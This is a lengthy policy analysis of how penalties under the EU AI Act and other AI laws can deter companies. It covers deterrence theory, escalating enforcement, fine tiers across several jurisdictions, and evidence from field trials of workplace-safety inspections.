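The table shows how many auditors each level of fine would require, assuming 5,000 systems, 400 hours per audit and 1,600 hours per post.

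| Systems audited each year | Chance of finding the breach | Fine that outweighs €200,000 | Posts for audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.98% | €20.4 million | 18 |
| 2.8% | 1.96% | €10.2 million | 35 |
| 5% | 3.5% | €5.7 million | 63 |
| 10% | 7% | €2.9 million | 125 |
| 23.8% | 16.7% | €1.2 million | 298 |

Staff and fines are therefore partial substitutes. Becker pointed out that raising fines costs almost nothing, unlike auditing, so if companies respond only to the average penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously. A legal cap on fines rules that policy out. A government that caps fines to protect small firms has to hire more auditors, find better ways to choose which cases to audit, or accept that some small firms will profit from breaking the law.

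*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar result for a company that audits people who try to game its scoring system. If the company audits everyone at the same rate, the people who lose least when caught are the last to be deterred, and deterring everyone makes sense only if audits cost nothing. An AI authority could audit small providers more often, but their tools usually affect fewer applicants, so it might reasonably leave some of their breaches undeterred.

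Better audits also lower the fine needed. If every audit found the breach, the required fine at 1.4% coverage would fall to €14.3 million, just under the ceiling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues for improving audits over hiring more auditors. In its example, an auditor who checks eight of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in them has a 32% chance of catching any given fault in one audit, and a 69% chance over three yearly audits.

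Repeated exposure to detection also lowers the fine needed for the hiring tool, if the provider saves the €200,000 only once, when it designs the product. Over five years on the market, the chance of detection adds up to about 4.8%, so a fine of €4.2 million is enough to deter it. If the provider saves the money every year, its gains grow along with its risk, and the fine still has to be about €20 million.

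Each company's risk of being fined also falls when many companies break the law. The German plan leaves time for about five contested fines a year. If 10% of the 5,000 systems broke the rules, 71 audits would find about five breaches and the agency could fine every company responsible. If 30% did, it would find about 15 and could issue fines for only a third of them. The yearly chance of a fine would drop to about 0.33%, and the fine would have to be around €60 million.

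Becker's rule also depends on companies' attitudes to risk. A 1% chance of losing €20 million and a 10% chance of losing €2 million cost the same on average, but a cautious company is deterred more by the first and a risk-seeking one by the second. Becker cited American data on seven serious crimes in which the likelihood of conviction usually mattered more than the severity of the sentence, but those data are poor evidence about software companies.

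### Why worse breaches need higher penalties

Even if high fines cost little to impose, setting every fine at the ceiling removes the incentive to avoid worse offences. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. To preserve what Stigler called marginal deterrence, each step towards a worse offence has to bring an additional expected penalty.

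Suppose the hiring tool's provider never tested for age bias and then learns that an audit is coming. It can admit that it didn't test, or it can invent the results. If both bring a €15 million fine, it has no financial reason to be honest. Inventing results may even be safer, since auditors might notice a missing test 70% of the time but an invented one only 35% of the time. To discourage this, the fine for inventing results would then have to be more than twice the fine for omitting the test.

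Under a €15 million ceiling, the fine for omitting the test would then have to stay below €7.5 million. But at 1.4% coverage, deterring the omission takes a fine of €20 million, so the authority can't deter it and also leave room for a heavier penalty. At 5% coverage, the two fines would be about €5.7 million and €11.4 million, both under the ceiling. An authority with too few auditors therefore has difficulty grading its penalties.

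Stigler also gave a reason for leniency towards first offenders. They may have broken the law almost by accident and be unlikely to do it again, in which case a heavy penalty is an unnecessary expense. He compared sentencing to statistical sampling, because the authority learns more about an offender's habits with each observation. A provider that leaves out the same bias test again after a written warning has probably not made an innocent mistake.

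He added that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence, because obeying the law then gives less protection against punishment. If audits wrongly failed 5% of compliant hiring tools, the fine needed to deter violations would rise from about €20 million to €22 million. If they wrongly failed 35%, it would roughly double, to about €41 million. This is another reason to check the findings of AI auditors, which are prone to false alarms.

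### Starting with advice

Becker and Stigler treated offenders as people who calculate. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) observed that many managers also want to obey the law. They proposed an "enforcement pyramid", in which the authority first tries persuasion, then a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent loss of the licence. The authority moves up a step only if the company doesn't respond, and returns to cooperation when the company does.

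The argument draws on Braithwaite's interviews and observations in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He found that the same manager could act from conscience at one time and for profit at another. An authority rarely knows which motive it is dealing with, and it risks causing resentment if it threatens a conscientious manager or inviting cheating if it trusts a cynical one. It should therefore begin by cooperating and then respond to how the company behaves. *Responsive Regulation* cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls in the Second World War, that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey as long as the 5% faced a credible threat of punishment.

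Persuasion costs less than litigation and produces more information. Nursing home inspectors who were friendly when they arrived nearly always got a useful tip from a staff member. An engineer who knows that a hiring tool scores graduation year might tell a polite auditor but not a hostile one.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the severe penalties at the top make the advice at the bottom effective. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, some of those with the greatest powers hardly ever used them, and commentators described one broadcasting regulator's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows". But Braithwaite acknowledged in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that the data could not show whether those regulators achieved better compliance than others.

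Becker's rule also supports escalation. Once an audit has found the bias, the authority knows where to look, and a retest would catch an uncorrected tool about 70% of the time. A fine of €286,000 is then enough to outweigh a €200,000 gain, and this is well below even the small provider's ceiling of €1.2 million. Escalation thus makes modest fines effective against breaches that the authority has already found. It does little to deter undiscovered breaches, because a calculating provider that expects only advice after its first audit loses nothing by waiting for that audit.

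### Objections to escalation

Companies can exploit the steps by stalling. If advice, a warning and a final notice each take six months, the provider of the hiring tool saves €300,000 before it faces a fine. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that a rational company may resist even cheap changes, because negotiation delays the cost and may win concessions. They replied that each refusal should bring heavier penalties and more frequent inspections, so that stalling is no longer profitable. This fails if the company can comply the day before the fine and owe nothing, because it then keeps the €300,000. The authority therefore needs short deadlines and, where the law allows, a fine calculated from the date of the first letter.

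Escalation can also be too slow when the harm is severe. Baldwin and Black (2008), who studied enforcement by the UK's environment department, noted in *Really Responsive Regulation* that a regulator facing a potential catastrophe may have to start near the top of the penalty scale. A biased hiring tool is less extreme, but applicants it rejects while the regulator spends 18 months sending letters won't get those vacancies back. Starting at the bottom is therefore a presumption that an authority can set aside, as EU market surveillance law already allows in urgent cases.

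Baldwin and Black also pointed out that some regulators rarely meet the same company twice. At 1.4% coverage, a threat to escalate at the next routine visit would not be credible. Retesting tools that failed would solve this and take little time. If the German agency found five breaches a year and each retest took 100 hours, retesting would use 500 of its 28,480 surveillance hours.

Different regulators may also send companies conflicting messages. The AI Office might still be advising the provider of a hiring tool while a national authority is preparing to fine an employer that uses it. The two regulators would have to agree on what each will demand and by when.

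The fairness objection is harder to answer. Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who argued that escalation punishes a lack of cooperation instead of harm. A cooperative company whose tool wrongly rejected thousands of people might receive advice, while an uncooperative one with a minor gap in its paperwork is fined. Published guidelines would reduce the inconsistency but could make the system rigid. As a compromise, the authority could base its first step on the seriousness of the harm and then decide how quickly to escalate based on the company's response.

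Baldwin and Black recount that Braithwaite later changed the model. In the revised version, the authority still starts by negotiating, then keeps negotiating with willing companies, uses deterrence against calculating ones, and removes incompetent or irrational ones from the market. This saves time if officials can tell the types apart, which is difficult when the same manager may behave in all three ways.

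The pyramid's popularity is weak evidence that it works. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that the pyramid appeals to officials partly because it endorses the professional independence they want.

### Limits on credible fines

A maximum fine deters a company only if the company can pay it and expects that it will have to. Suppose the small provider has assets of €300,000. A €1.2 million fine can take no more than that, so even with a 17% chance of detection, the provider's expected loss is only about €50,000. The authority would have to catch it two times out of three to outweigh the €200,000 gain. Owners can weaken the fine further by keeping money outside the company. An order to withdraw the tool would deter the provider more, because it stops the income whether or not the company has any savings.

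Fines also do little about breaches caused by ignorance. A provider that doesn't know graduation year can stand in for age isn't weighing a gain against a risk, and will probably correct the fault once someone explains it. High fines may persuade some companies to pay for legal advice, but a clear guide or a free test program would reach more. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for incompetence was to persuade the company to accept a consultant's help.

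Bad publicity can add to the deterrent effect of a fine. Ayres and Braithwaite describe interviews with executives whose companies had been through scandals. The executives cared deeply about reputation for its own sake, although serious financial damage was not widespread. If a finding of age discrimination cost the larger provider €5 million in lost contracts, the necessary fine would fall from €20 million to €15 million. But publicity, like a fine, usually follows only if somebody finds the breach. If the chance of detection were 1%, the small provider would be deterred only if it expected to lose €18.8 million in business, nearly half its annual turnover, on top of the maximum fine.

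A very large penalty can deter less than a moderate one if officials are afraid to use it. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are extreme. *Responsive Regulation* gives the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for anything but the worst offences. If an authority would impose a €5 million fine every time it found a certain breach but a €15 million fine only one time in four, the larger fine would average only €3.75 million per breach found. A range of penalties lets officials choose one they can defend.

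*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) simulates a contest between an auditor and an AI company that has to remove people's data from its models. In the simulation, very high penalties added costs for society without a proportional gain in compliance. This result depends on the simulation's settings, so it can't show at what point a real fine becomes too high.

Courts may also reduce fines or delay payment. If a court halves a €15 million fine and the company pays after five years, the fine is worth about €6.5 million today at 3% interest. The detection probability then has to be 3.1% instead of 1.3% for the fine to deter. Large companies are best placed to obtain such reductions and delays. *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* (1981) argued that they exploit the complexity of the law and of their own accounts, and that authorities typically lack the political will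 and the resources to prove a crime. Ireland's experience with appeals suggests that delay remains a serious problem even for an authority willing to impose very large fines.

### A 2026 model of enforceable penalties

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) presents a formal model of how large a penalty courts will enforce in private contracts, though it doesn't cover regulators' fines. It starts from the AI Act's requirement that people be able to override a high-risk system. A customer can't easily see whether a provider employs staff capable of doing this. The provider can make its promise more believable by agreeing to pay a penalty if those staff fail to catch an error.

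The penalty must be larger than the customer's loss, because the customer can't prove every failure. If the customer can prove 80% of them, the penalty must be at least 1.25 times the loss. This is Becker's reasoning again, with the chance of proof in place of the chance of detection. If the reviewers rely on the same underlying AI model as the system they review, they may share its mistakes, which lowers the chance of proof. If it falls to 48%, the penalty must be about 2.1 times the loss.

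English courts will enforce a penalty larger than the loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that keeping capable human reviewers counts as such an interest, but only in markets where penalty clauses are large enough to show which providers have those reviewers. This argument is circular, because large clauses can show this only if companies expect courts to enforce them, and on Bauer's assumption courts will enforce them only where they already show it.

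In the version for England, a court enforces four times the loss when it recognises the interest and otherwise only the loss itself. The multiple that companies come to expect is:

new expected multiple = 1 + 3 × share of cases in which the current multiple is large enough

If companies expect courts to enforce penalties of twice the loss, that is enough in about 46% of cases, and the expected multiple rises to 2.38 and then keeps rising until it reaches 4. If they expect 1.5 times the loss, that is enough in only about 1% of cases, and the multiple falls back towards 1. The threshold between these two outcomes is about 1.77. Bauer concludes that a long shortage of insurance could push expectations below this threshold, because providers couldn't pay large penalties, and that expectations might stay low after insurance became available again.

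Bauer used the proof checker Lean to verify part of the mathematics, including the result that expectations that fall below the dividing line stay there as long as conditions are no better than before the shock. The assumptions are much less well supported. Bauer knows of no court ruling on whether human review of AI work is a legitimate interest, and one ruling against it would reduce the English multiple to 1. The multiple of four comes from a single dispute over a default interest rate. Bauer chose the other values from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from contracts, and other plausible values would put the dividing line anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.2.

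The model also treats a provider's capital as fixed, although a provider that understood the danger could hold more. Companies can sometimes avoid the rule on penalties by rewording the payment as part of the price. Bauer, who discloses running a compliance firm, shows that the harm in those cases can't exceed the cost of redrafting.

For regulators, the model is at most an analogy. A legislature sets the ceiling on an authority's fines, and that ceiling doesn't depend on whether a market for penalty clauses works. The figures 1.77 and 4 therefore don't show whether €15 million is enough. The limit on what a provider can pay still applies to fines, because an authority, like a customer, can't collect money the provider doesn't have.

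## Penalty tiers in AI laws

An AI law normally sets a maximum penalty and lets the regulator or a court choose the amount in each case. Most maximums rise in steps, which can depend on the type of breach, the size of the firm, whether the firm corrects the fault after a warning, how long the breach lasts and whether the firm has broken the law before. The EU sets its fines mainly by type of breach and size of firm. American laws use correction periods, daily penalties and higher amounts for repeat offenders more than the EU does.

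### Type of breach

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three ceilings on fines. A company that uses a banned practice, such as inferring employees' emotions from their faces, can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. For breaching most other duties, including those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, the ceiling is €15 million or 3%. For giving an authority or a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, it is €7.5 million or 1%.

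The July 2026 amendments did not change these amounts, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked. They added two duties to the middle tier, both about sharing information along the supply chain. If a company supplies the model inside a hiring tool and refuses to agree in writing what information and access the tool's provider will get, an authority can now fine the supplier as well.

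Article 101 sets a separate ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover for fines on providers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, and refusing to answer an information request is enough to incur one (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, whereas Article 99 treats intent and negligence only as factors in setting the fine.

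The GDPR has two tiers of fines. Breaches of organisational duties, such as security and record-keeping, carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover. Breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights carry up to €20 million or 4%. The AI Act's ceiling for banned practices is higher than anything in the GDPR, and its ceiling for most other duties is between the two GDPR tiers.

The AI Act's tiers for high-risk systems fit poorly with the theory of marginal deterrence, because the ceiling for misleading an authority is lower than the ceiling for the breach a company might want to hide. In the earlier example, auditors notice a missing bias test 70% of the time and an invented one 35% of the time. With fines at their ceilings, a provider that invents results loses less on average than one that admits it never tested. The first could receive both fines, totalling 4% of turnover, for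 an average loss of 1.4% per audit. The second faces a fine of 3%, for an average loss of 2.1%.

An authority can correct this by reducing fines for honest companies, since the Act requires it to consider cooperation and whether the company reported the breach itself. In the example, a company is better off admitting an omission only if the fine for it stays below 2% of turnover. Companies would have a reason to rely on such a discount if the authority published it in advance.

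### Size of the firm

Each EU tier sets a fixed amount and a percentage. The maximum fine is the higher of the two for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized firm, which EU law defines as having fewer than 250 staff and normally no more than €50 million in turnover. The next table shows the results for three companies, of which only the smallest qualifies for the lower figure.

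| Ceiling | Turnover of €40 million | Turnover of €1 billion | Turnover of €100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | €2.8 million | €70 million | €7 billion |
| AI Act, most other duties | €1.2 million | €30 million | €3 billion |
| AI Act, misleading information | €400,000 | €10 million | €1 billion |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million | €30 million | €3 billion |
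| GDPR, lower tier | €10 million | €20 million | €2 billion |
| GDPR, upper tier | €20 million | €40 million | €4 billion |

The GDPR and Article 101 of the AI Act have no lower-figure rule. If a small provider's hiring tool breaks both the GDPR and the AI Act, the maximum fine from the data protection authority could therefore be nearly 17 times the maximum from the AI authority. The AI authority would have to take into account any GDPR fine for the same conduct.

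The 2026 amendments extended the lower-figure rule to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Under the amending regulation by the European Parliament and Council, the rule applies to their fines for breaching ordinary duties or giving misleading information, but not to fines for banned practices. For a small mid-cap with €120 million in turnover, the maximum fine for an ordinary breach fell from €15 million to €3.6 million, while the maximum for a banned practice stayed at €35 million.

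These rules create sudden jumps in the maximum fine. A firm with €150 million in turnover faces at most €4.5 million for an ordinary breach, but €15 million once it grows too large to qualify for the lower cap. If a court reads the text literally, a start-up with no sales in the previous year has a ceiling of zero, because the ceiling is 3% of turnover. A court might reject that reading, but until one does, an authority would be safer ordering the firm to correct or withdraw the product.

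Outside the EU, four laws that apply to AI use fixed amounts and ignore turnover.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Chance to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026 | $12,000 for a curable violation, $200,000 for an incurable one, $40,000 a day for a continuing one | 60 days |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $20,000 per violation | 60 days, with exceptions, until 2030 |
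| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | $500 for a first violation and others on the same day, then $1,500 each | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | 30 million won, about $20,000 | Correction orders, and at least a year's grace period for fines |

Colorado's new law replaces its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, but a court challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could still delay it. The law drops the "high-risk" category and covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the law no longer mentions algorithmic discrimination, which it leaves to existing law. An employer could breach the new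 law by refusing a rejected applicant a human review, but a biased ranking of applicants would not in itself be a breach.

The argument for basing fines on a percentage of turnover is that fixed amounts do little to deter the largest companies. A company with €100 billion in annual turnover takes in €15 million in about 80 minutes and the Texas maximum of $200,000 in about one minute. South Korea's ceiling is too low to deter even a small provider. One that saves €200,000 a year by not testing its hiring tool would still save money if the government fined it the maximum every year.

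Turnover measures a company's ability to pay, but it is a poor measure of what the company gained or whom it harmed. A supermarket group with €100 billion in sales could face a maximum fine of €3 billion for misusing a hiring tool in one country. The tool's provider, with €40 million in sales, could face a maximum of only €1.2 million for a fault that affected thousands of employers. Basing fines on turnover also gives lawyers more to dispute. In the Danish case against ILVA, the courts took years to settle whether the parent group's sales counted.

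Per-violation penalties avoid some of these problems because they can grow with the number of people affected. If an employer in Colorado failed to give 290 rejected applicants the required notice, the maximum penalty would be $5.8 million, provided a court counted each applicant separately, as the state's consumer protection law generally does. In New York City, each missing notice is also a separate violation, so 300 missing notices could cost $150,000 on the first day and $450,000 after that. Few employers would expect penalties this large for a procedural mistake, and a court might find them disproportionate.

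### National rules in Germany and Spain

Member states had to write their own penalty rules by August 2025, to settle the procedure and to cover duties that Article 99 doesn't list. Many were late. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026) found that only three of 19 countries surveyed (Denmark, Finland and Italy) had a national AI law in place in April 2026.

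In Germany, the final version of the federal government's bill took effect on July 29, two days after the EU amendments. It keeps the three EU ceilings on fines and adds a fourth, of €50,000, for breaches of other duties. These include giving the authority documents and access to logs, assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, and explaining a decision to the person it affected.

The last of these matters most to a rejected applicant. An employer that refuses to explain how the hiring tool affected its decision can be fined at most €50,000 under the German act. The Hamburg data protection authority fined a finance company €492,000 for breaches that included a similar failure, so an applicant's lawyer might do better to complain under the GDPR.

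The ceiling also depends on who supervises the employer. The AI Office can fine companies it supervises up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including those that Article 99 leaves out. A company with €1 billion in turnover that develops a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model and uses it to recruit could be fined up to €30 million for refusing an explanation. An unrelated German employer using the same tool could be fined up to €50,000.

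Germany's fourth tier may also encourage providers not to answer the authority. A provider with €40 million in turnover risks a €400,000 fine if it sends a misleading answer, but €50,000 if it sends nothing. The gap may be smaller in practice because refusing documents could also breach the provider's separate duty to demonstrate that its system complies, which falls in the 3% tier. The agency can also use coercive payments to force a reply.

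A Spanish bill further divides the EU tiers into very serious, serious and minor breaches. The Congreso de los Diputados (2026) published the bill in June, and it was still before a committee in August, when the Congreso's documentation department published its dossier, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The ceilings in the next table come from *The Government approves the draft Organic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm ECIJA.

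| Category | Examples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious | Banned practices | €35 million or 7% |
| Very serious | Failing to report a serious incident | €15 million or 3% |
| Serious | Selling a high-risk system without a quality management system or technical file; failing to provide human oversight; obstructing an inspection; misleading an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Minor | Giving inaccurate or incomplete information; labelling and paperwork faults | €500,000 or 0.5% |

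The Spanish bill sets a higher maximum fine for failing to report an incident than for selling a system that doesn't comply. There is a good argument for this, because an authority can't stop harm that it doesn't know about. But the bill puts most breaches by providers in a tier far below the EU maximum. If the €40 million provider sold its hiring tool without a proper technical file, it could be fined up to €1.2 million in Germany but only €400,000 in Spain. The Spanish authority would have to impose that fine every second year to offset a saving of €200,000 a year.

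Whether Spain may do this is debatable. A lawyer could argue that a member state can't lower a ceiling that an EU regulation sets. The Spanish government could reply that the regulation leaves penalty rules to member states and allows fines "up to" the ceiling, so a state may reserve the highest amounts for the worst cases.

The bill has one rule that links penalties directly to capacity. If an authority that supervises AI in a regulated product tells AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, that it lacks the staff, money or technical means, AESIA takes over the authority's inspections and power to impose penalties until the authority can handle them itself. This should prevent some cases from stalling, as long as AESIA's 55 or so staff have time for them and the authority is willing to admit the problem.

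Member states must report their fines, and any related court cases, to the Commission every year. The Commission must review the state of penalties by 2 August 2028. By then, the high-risk duties will have applied to hiring tools for only eight months, which is probably too short to show whether the Spanish or German tiers work better.

### Public bodies

The AI Act lets each member state decide how far authorities may fine public bodies. Germany has ruled out such fines completely. Spain's bill replaces them with warnings and corrective measures. If a German state government uses the hiring tool to recruit teachers and ignores its duties, the supervising authority can issue orders but can't fine it. Before issuing an order, the authority must let the body that oversees the state government comment, unless the matter is urgent.

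The European Data Protection Supervisor can impose small fines on EU institutions, up to €1.5 million for banned practices and up to €750,000 for other breaches. The money goes back into the EU budget, which funds the institutions.

Exempting public bodies from fines is defensible, because a fine on a school or council takes money from the people it serves. But the exemption also removes an authority's main threat against some of the most consequential users of AI, such as welfare offices and police forces. Public naming, parliamentary questions and court orders can replace part of that pressure. Ireland's data protection commission does fine schools and councils.

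### Setting the amount and punishing repetition

Fines can be lower than the ceiling, and Article 99(7) lists the circumstances that an authority should weigh when setting the amount. They include the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered, the company's size and market share, what it gained, and whether it acted intentionally. Cooperation, self-reporting, help for the people harmed and earlier fines for the same conduct can all reduce the fine.

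The list doesn't include a company's previous breaches. Article 100, on EU institutions, does include "similar previous infringements", and so does the equivalent list in the GDPR. A national authority can still count a second offence as "any other aggravating or mitigating factor". But a provider could argue that the legislators deliberately left out previous breaches, so the authority should explain carefully why the earlier breach matters in the case.

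Other laws address repeat violations more explicitly. New York City's maximum penalty triples after the first day. Spain's authorities could adjust a fine for recurrence, according to DLA Piper (2026). In Colorado, a repeat offender can lose its right to a warning. Enforcing any of these rules requires good records. An authority that settles a case informally, without clearly recording the breach, may be unable to prove two years later that the next one is a repeat.

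### Time to correct

Texas and Colorado give a company 60 days to correct a breach before the attorney general can seek a penalty. In Texas, the company must send a written statement that it has corrected the breach, with supporting documents and an account of how it changed its internal policies. If it fails to honor that statement, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 per violation. The range for a breach that cannot be corrected is $80,000 to $200,000, so the penalty depends heavily on whether a court thinks the company could have corrected the breach.

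Colorado's cure period has more exceptions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an official summary of the law, limits it to actions that begin before 2030. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* explains that the attorney general can skip it by showing that the employer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Shook, Hardy & Bacon note that the period protects only against civil penalties, so the attorney general can immediately ask a court to stop the practice.

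Correction periods save staff time when a company has made an honest mistake. A provider that didn't realise graduation year stands in for age may fix the tool within weeks, and the authority avoids a contested case. Germany's agency has time for only about five contested cases a year. A right to correct also makes a new law less frightening for small firms.

An automatic right to correct violations gives a calculating provider a reason to delay compliance until its first audit, just as a policy of starting with advice does, however high the maximum fine. Colorado's exception for knowing violations reduces this problem, but only if the attorney general can prove what the company knew.

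The EU gives companies no general right to avoid a fine by correcting the fault. A national authority can set a deadline for correction and still impose a fine. In cases that the AI Office handles, a company can offer commitments, and the Office may make them binding and close the case. The Office can reopen the case if the facts change, or if the company misled it or breaks a commitment. Breaking a commitment carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. For serious cases, this system seems better than the Texas rule because the Office can refuse a weak offer, though judging an offer takes more staff time than accepting a company's statement that it has corrected the fault.

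South Korea has suspended fines for at least a year from January 2026 while companies and officials learn the new rules. During such a period, officials should still record the breaches they find, so that they know which are common when they start issuing fines.

### Daily penalties

Once an authority has found a breach, a modest daily penalty can be enough to make leaving it uncorrected unprofitable. A provider that saves €200,000 a year by not correcting its hiring tool gains about €550 a day, which is less than New York City's penalty of $1,500 a day.

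The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to impose daily penalties on companies that refuse an inspection, ignore an order or break a commitment. The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €5,500 a day for a company with €40 million in annual turnover, €137,000 for one with €1 billion and €13.7 million for one with €100 billion. At the maximum rate, the total reaches 3% of annual turnover after 219 days, which is the ceiling for an ordinary fine on a large company. The AI Act does not give national authorities this power, so they have to rely on national law.

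A Texas court can impose $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues, while the AI Office's daily penalty runs only from the date set in its decision. The Texas court can therefore penalize a company for the months before anyone noticed the violation, but someone has to prove when it began.

Companies object that daily penalties pressure them to give in before a court has heard their side. This is a fair concern when the rules are new and the breach is doubtful. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fines and daily penalties, and a company with a strong case can ask them to suspend payment. The authority also has to decide on which day the company complied, which is another reason to write specific orders.

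### Orders to withdraw a system

An order to take the hiring tool off the market can cost its provider more than the maximum fine. If the tool brings in half of the provider's €40 million turnover, one month off the market costs it about €1.7 million in sales, compared with a maximum fine of €1.2 million. Withdrawal also protects applicants immediately, whereas a fine may take years to collect.

An order's effect depends on whether an appeal suspends it. Under Germany's act, an appeal doesn't suspend an order by BaFin, the financial supervisor, so a bank ordered to stop using a faulty credit-scoring system would have to do so immediately. The act has no such rule for the Federal Network Agency, which supervises private employers' hiring tools. An appeal against that agency's order would normally suspend it unless the agency declares the order immediately enforceable and gives reasons, and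 a court could reverse that declaration.

Withdrawing the tool would also hurt employers that depend on it, and a mistaken order could ruin a small company. An authority therefore needs stronger evidence for a withdrawal than for a warning. It might first restrict the tool, for example by forbidding automatic rejections while the provider retests it.

### What the authority has to prove

Each step in a penalty scale adds something that the authority must prove, often with different staff.

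| What raises the penalty | Evidence | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | What the system does, and that no exception applies | Engineer and lawyer |
| Breach of a high-risk duty | A missing document or test, or a measured fault | Technical reader or statistician |
| Misleading information | What the company's own records contained when it replied | Data analyst |
| Size of firm | Staff numbers and turnover, including linked companies | Accountant |
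| Number of people affected | Applicants' records from each employer | Data analyst |
| Duration | Dates, logs and versions of the model | Engineer |
| Knowing or repeated breach | Internal messages and earlier warnings | Investigator |

The EU's middle tier sets the same maximum fine for a missing bias test as for a biased tool. This helps a weak authority because it can fine a provider for not testing, which takes far less statistical skill than proving discrimination. A high fine would still be hard to defend without evidence of harm, because the authority has to weigh the number of people affected and the damage they suffered.

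Officials may then concentrate on paperwork. A provider with a fair tool but incomplete records might be fined, while one with a biased tool and complete records escapes a penalty. Texas law, by contrast, bans AI developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes isn't enough on its own to prove intent. An attorney general with skilled statisticians could therefore show that a hiring tool ranks older people lower and still lose the case.

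Laws with many penalty tiers are fairer in theory but give companies more to dispute. Spain's bill treats supplying misleading information as a serious breach and supplying merely inaccurate information as a minor one. For the €40 million provider, having a breach classed as minor instead of serious would halve the maximum fine from €400,000 to €200,000. A provider that had sent the wrong test results would say it had made a mistake, and the authority would need an analyst to show that the provider had the correct results in its files all along.

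### Personal liability and where the money goes

The AI Act's fines apply to operators, which are usually companies, and the Act has no separate tier for managers. Member states can add their own penalties, including criminal ones for banned practices. In Texas, if the attorney general successfully sues a person or firm and recommends further sanctions, a state agency can suspend or revoke the offender's licence or impose a penalty of up to $100,000.

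Personal penalties would help most where a company has too little money to pay a fine. An owner who has emptied the company's accounts can ignore a €1.2 million fine, but not a ban on running another company. Personal penalties might also deter managers who treat fines as a business expense. But several people usually contribute to a faulty AI system, and prosecutors may single out the person who signed the form. Engineers might also stop writing down their doubts, which would deprive auditors of useful evidence.

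Germany's general rules allow a fine on a company only if a manager committed an offence. The 2026 act drops that condition for the three EU tiers, so the authority can fine a provider for a missing bias test without identifying the manager responsible. The condition remains for the €50,000 tier.

Fines imposed by the AI Office go into the EU's general budget, and Irish data protection fines go to the state. If authorities could keep the money, a single €1 million fine would pay for about nine senior German officials for a year. But authorities would then have a reason to pursue rich companies over harmful ones, and companies would use this to contest their fines. Income from fines is also unreliable. Ireland has collected only €20 million of more than €4 billion in fines.

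Recovering costs, as the AI Office may do, is a reasonable compromise. At the German bill's rate of €67.60 an hour for senior staff, a 400-hour audit costs about €27,000. Germany's act also lets BaFin charge financial firms for AI inspections and any outside help it brings in. These sums are too small to tempt an authority to pursue weak cases, but they could pay for the next audit if the government lets the authority keep them.

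## Field trials of inspections, auditors and escalating penalties

Escalating penalties are useful only if they make companies behave better. Researchers can test this in field trials by treating similar companies differently and comparing them afterwards.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet, so nobody can have run a field trial of how to enforce them. Researchers studying New York City's law counted audits and the faults in them, but had no comparison group of employers the law didn't cover. Regulators of workplace safety and factory pollution have had decades to experiment, and four studies from those fields bear on choices an AI authority will face.

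### What an inspection changes

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years.

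The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of companies' own safety logs. Inspectors often find incomplete logs and order better ones, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, after the federal safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled. An AI authority that orders a provider to improve its logs should likewise expect more recorded faults in the following year, even if the hiring tool has improved.

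Inspections did not visibly damage the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so a moderate loss is still possible.

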